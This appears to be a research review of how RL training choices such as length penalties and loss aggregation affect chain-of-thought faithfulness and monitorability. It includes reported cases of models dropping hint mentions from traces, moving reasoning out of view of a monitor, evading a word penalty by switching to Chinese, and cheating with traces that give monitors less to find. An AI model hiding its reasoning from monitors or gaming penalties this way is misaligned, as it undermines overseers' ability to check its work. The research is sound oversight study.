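In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked the monitor score while training two small models with GRPO. When they trained on maths alone, the score rose by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, then fell by 0.04 over the next 500. With a mixture of maths, code, science and instruction-following data, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The early figures use the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and the late figures measure the change from that peak. A checkpoint that scored high by chance would inflate the early change and lower the late one, so the real difference between the two periods is probably smaller.

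They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems with three length caps. The table gives the monitor score by type of test question.

| Length cap | Maths | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

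A higher cap on reasoning length during training made the model slightly more accurate but harder to monitor. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the higher cap encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning. Their result and OpenAI's can both hold, though they seem to conflict, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasons, while Xiong and colleagues varied the cap during training.

Part of the decline may come from the evaluation's limit of 8,192 tokens per response. A model that had learned to write longer responses would more often reach the limit before answering. The scores are also low throughout.

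Xiong and colleagues don't name their aggregation rule, but they probably used the token mean. They used the verl library, and verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists the token mean as the default, including in all its GRPO example scripts. If they did use the token mean, monitorability fell with longer caps even without the sequence mean's incentive to lengthen failed responses.

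### Does a length penalty make traces less faithful?

Arora and Zanette gave a wrong response a reward of 0 and a correct one

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average correct response to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ squeezes $z$ into the range from 0 to 1. They ran the professor test on models with 7 billion parameters, using about 5,000 questions and matching keywords.

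| | Before this training | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.622 | 0.583 | 0.480 | 0.518 | 0.515 |

Faithfulness fell, but not steadily, and it stayed well above the 0.301 of a model without long reasoning.

A replication in early 2026 found that the direction of the result depends on the definition of faithfulness. Keyword matching roughly reproduced the published scores. When a language model instead judged whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint, the same models scored as more faithful as the penalty grew. Two other models showed the same rise after training with this kind of penalty, and the rise remained when responses of similar length were compared. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the scores considerably.

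A plausible explanation is that long traces have more room for a passing mention. A trace that considers the professor's view, sets it aside and then argues for D passes the keyword test but fails the dependence test. If the penalty removes such passages, mentions become rarer while a larger share of traces openly defer to the professor. The better definition depends on the reader's purpose. Any mention of the professor helps someone who only needs a warning, but a passing mention could mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose D.

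Shortening the trace can also move reasoning into the final answer. Arora and Zanette give an example in which a traveller changes half of $300 into pounds and half into euros. With α = 0.4, the model's trace lists three general steps without numbers. The arithmetic appears only in the final answer, so a monitor that reads only the trace could not check it.

### Three ways to shorten reasoning

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of controlling response length during training, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The first cuts responses off at a fixed budget. The second puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any deviation from it. The third rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem. They used GRPO but don't state how they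 aggregated the loss.

Their measure of faithfulness is how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The observer (another language model) might see the model's prediction for one patient and then guess its prediction for a patient who differs in a single risk factor. If the observer is right with probability $a_{\text{no}}$ without the trace and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, then

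$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, the largest drop was from 38 to 20 percent. But the group-relative penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65 percent and raised the score from 30 to 33 percent.

Much of the drop in faithfulness came from inconsistent answers rather than from the text of the traces. The trained models often gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and a trace can't help an observer predict an answer that varies at random. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency but only 0.46 with the change in length. An aggregation rule that made a model's answers less consistent would therefore lower its faithfulness score even if its traces were just as good.

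The monitor score fell less. When the prompt revealed a user's opinions, no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, even with traces up to 70 percent shorter. In medical questions with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favour answer A, the drop was usually 0.1 or less. But at the lowest target length, 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B's falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

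These losses correlated at 0.68 with how much training had compressed the traces relative to the original model. Absolute length predicted them poorly. Olmo3-7B with the lowest target scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B with a fixed budget scored 0.83 even though its traces were shorter.

The information disappeared in two ways. Among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the suggested answer, the share whose trace ignored the remark rose from 6 to 40 percent. Qwen3-4B tended to keep the remark but present it as agreement with its own clinical argument, and the share of traces that did this rose from 11 to 37 percent. This resembles the detour in the professor example, but the 2026 replication found that detour less common after a length penalty. The type of pressure may explain the difference. A 512-token target pushes every response towards the same length, while the replication's penalty only ranked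 correct responses against each other. The group-relative penalty of Lewis-Lim and colleagues is the most similar to the replication's, and it didn't cause the large losses.

In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues (2025), a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. The models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words.

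### When does brevity become unreadable?

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), whose work Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise, try to predict when pressure on a trace will damage it. They separate the reward for the output from any reward for the text of the trace, and distinguish three relationships between them:

- The rewards are *aligned* if writing a trace that scores well makes the model do reasoning that also improves its answer. Rewarding sound intermediate steps is an example.
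- They are *orthogonal* if some trace can score well and still describe the reasoning that the answer needs. A rule that the model must write in capital letters would qualify.
- They are *in conflict* if no trace can do both. A penalty for mentioning cheating conflicts with a reward that the model can earn only by cheating.

Their experiments support the prediction that monitorability falls only when the rewards conflict. In one task, the model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state. It needed to write down the intermediate states to get this right, but a penalty on length above a threshold left too little room to write them in words. The model learned to use abbreviations that a monitor could no longer interpret with confidence.

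An aggregation rule adds no reward for the trace, but the effective reward under the sequence mean acts like one. If the model halves the length of a correct trace by replacing sentences with symbols, each token gets twice the reward. Halving the length with shorter plain sentences earns the same bonus, so on most problems the pressure is orthogonal. Conflict is more likely when the model must write down many steps, because abbreviation may then be the only way to save tokens. Even then, the sequence mean puts less pressure on the model than a strict length threshold, since a long correct response still has a positive effective reward. Dividing by a constant gives no bonus for brevity.

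The sequence mean favours longer wrong responses, which leaves plenty of room to explain everything. Under this framework, that pressure is orthogonal and should do no harm. But the framework covers only whether a readable trace is possible, not whether a monitor will find the important sentence in it.

### What follows for the three rules?

None of the penalties in these studies has the same incentives as the sequence mean.

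| Pressure | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | Favours short ones | Favours long ones |
| Token mean over a large batch, constant | No preference | No preference |
| Penalty of Arora and Zanette | Favours short ones | No preference |
| Fixed budget | Must fit the budget | No preference |
| Target length in the prompt | Favours the target | Favours the target |
| Group-relative penalty | Favours short ones | Penalises long ones |

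The sequence mean favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones. The length penalties on correct answers resemble only the first preference. The preference for long incorrect answers has no tested counterpart in this literature, and the group-relative penalty favors shorter ones instead. Adly and colleagues trained a medical model with a reward that combined both preferences, but the model's longer, more repetitive text provides little evidence about faithfulness.

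The sequence mean can penalize long correct responses strongly. In the distilled model of Nohara and colleagues, the standard deviation of response lengths was 0.45 times their mean. If half of the responses are correct, a correct response one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.155 of effective reward under the sequence mean, where a correct answer is worth 1. Arora and Zanette's penalty would need an α of about 0.67 to subtract as much, larger than any they used. At a success rate of 80 percent, the equivalent α is about 0.27.

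Arora and Zanette's training runs suggest that this pull is real. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no length penalty, but with the division by length in their software, and its average response to MATH500 problems fell from 5,278 to 3,077 tokens. They attribute this to the division, because training didn't change lengths when they removed it. But on easier grade-school problems, responses grew from 705 to 1,108 tokens. They don't report correct and wrong responses separately, so correct responses may not have been the ones that shrank.

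If their faithfulness runs used the same software setting, which seems likely, those models were trained under two pressures towards short correct answers at once. The aggregation rule could then explain part of the change in faithfulness measured in those runs and in the replication. A hint test on the model trained with α = 0 would help separate the effects of the two pressures.

The checker decides which responses are correct, so a model that cheats on a coding task and passes the tests counts as a success. The sequence mean then gives each token of a 500-token cheating response four times the reward of a token in a 2,000-token one. If the longer trace has more tokens because the model discusses whether and how to cheat, the sequence mean favours the trace with less for a monitor to find. A constant divisor still rewards cheating, but it gives tokens in both responses equal weight, so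 shorter cheating responses get no extra reward per token. For detecting misconduct, the pull towards short successes may therefore matter more than the longer failures, although the evidence for that pull is weaker.

Aggregation might also affect monitorability without changing length. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on hard problems produced an average monitor score of 0.21, compared with 0.36 for medium problems and 0.39 for easy ones. A token mean over the whole batch gives more weight to prompts with long responses, which are often the hard ones. That could reduce gains in monitorability, though shifting some weight towards hard problems is much milder than training only on them. Xiong and colleagues also found that monitor scores tended to be higher when a model's entropy was lower. This doesn't yet favour any aggregation rule, because existing comparisons disagree about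 which one keeps entropy stable.

### Do longer failed traces help a monitor or bury the signal?

Longer traces can help monitoring because they offer more chances to see how the model reached its answer. Suppose that each 1,000 tokens of real reasoning has an independent 10 percent chance of including a mention of a hint that influenced the answer. A 4,000-token trace then has a 34 percent chance of including at least one mention, and an 8,000-token trace has a 57 percent chance. A failed attempt that includes several approaches can also help a developer find where the model went wrong.

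If the extra 4,000 tokens only repeat earlier steps, the probability stays at 34 percent. The monitor then has twice as much text to read, which takes more compute and creates more chances to miss the mention or raise a false alarm. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that faithfulness decays over long reasoning chains, and the results on longer training caps are consistent with this.

The sequence mean reduces the penalty on a long failure whatever the additional text contains, so it gives no reason to expect new reasoning there. Repetition is an easy way to add tokens. The extra text is therefore somewhat more likely to hide the signal than to reveal it, but nobody has measured what that text contains in these failures.

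Hint tests may be unusually sensitive to this problem. Xiong and colleagues use hints that point to wrong answers, and so do Lewis-Lim and colleagues in their medical questions, so every response that follows such a hint is wrong. Training that changed how a model writes when it is wrong could affect exactly these traces. But a model that trusts a hint may not write like one struggling with a hard problem, so the longer wrong responses seen in maths training may not appear in a hint test. The looped-model study used correct guesses as hints on many tasks. Using both correct and incorrect hints would show whether the difference matters.

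### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train the same model on the same data under each of the three rules. Two further versions of the sequence mean, each dividing by length for only one kind of response, would separate the effects of dividing by length for each kind. In the table, $L$ is the response's length, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $C$ is a constant.

| Version | Divisor for correct responses | Divisor for wrong responses | Incentive |
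|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | $L$ | $L$ | Short successes, long failures |
| Token mean | $N$ | $N$ | Almost none |
| Constant | $C$ | $C$ | None |
| Correct only | $L$ | $C$ | Short successes |
| Wrong only | $C$ | $L$ | Long failures |

All versions should share the same advantage formula, clipping, length cap and treatment of cut-off responses. The program should compute the divisors over the whole batch, so that splitting it into micro-batches doesn't change the rule. The rules also produce updates of different sizes, which could make one model learn more than another, so the experimenters would need to tune the learning rate for each rule or rescale the updates to a common size.

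Each version needs several runs, using the same set of random seeds across versions. Two runs with the same seed start under the same conditions, but their responses diverge after the first update, so a single pair can still differ by chance.

The hint tests should then compare the models in two ways. Comparing them after the same number of training steps shows the total effect of the rule, including any effect through length. Comparing responses of similar length to the same questions shows whether anything else about the traces has changed. Accuracy needs matching as well as length. It often peaks at an intermediate length, in code as well as maths according to Nohara and colleagues, so two models can be equally accurate while writing very different amounts of text. The matching shouldn't pair an early checkpoint of one model with a late checkpoint of the other, because monitorability itself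 changes during training.

The results should give separate scores for mentioning the hint and depending on it, along with the true positive and true negative rates behind the monitor score. A second monitor that sees only the final answer would show how much the trace contributes to that score. In the hint study by Li and colleagues, the trace contributed nothing.

For the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in faithfulness, each version also needs about 1,570 answers that switched to the hint, before allowing for variation between runs. With 500 such answers per version, the test could detect only differences of about 9 points or more with the same reliability.

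A smaller version would be fairly easy to run. Arora and Zanette have published their code and trained models. Each of their runs took 100 training steps and about 20 hours, and the 7-billion-parameter model used eight processors. One could train that model several times without a length penalty, dividing by length in some runs and not in others, and then give each trained model the hint test. This would be the first direct measurement of how an aggregation rule affects faithfulness.
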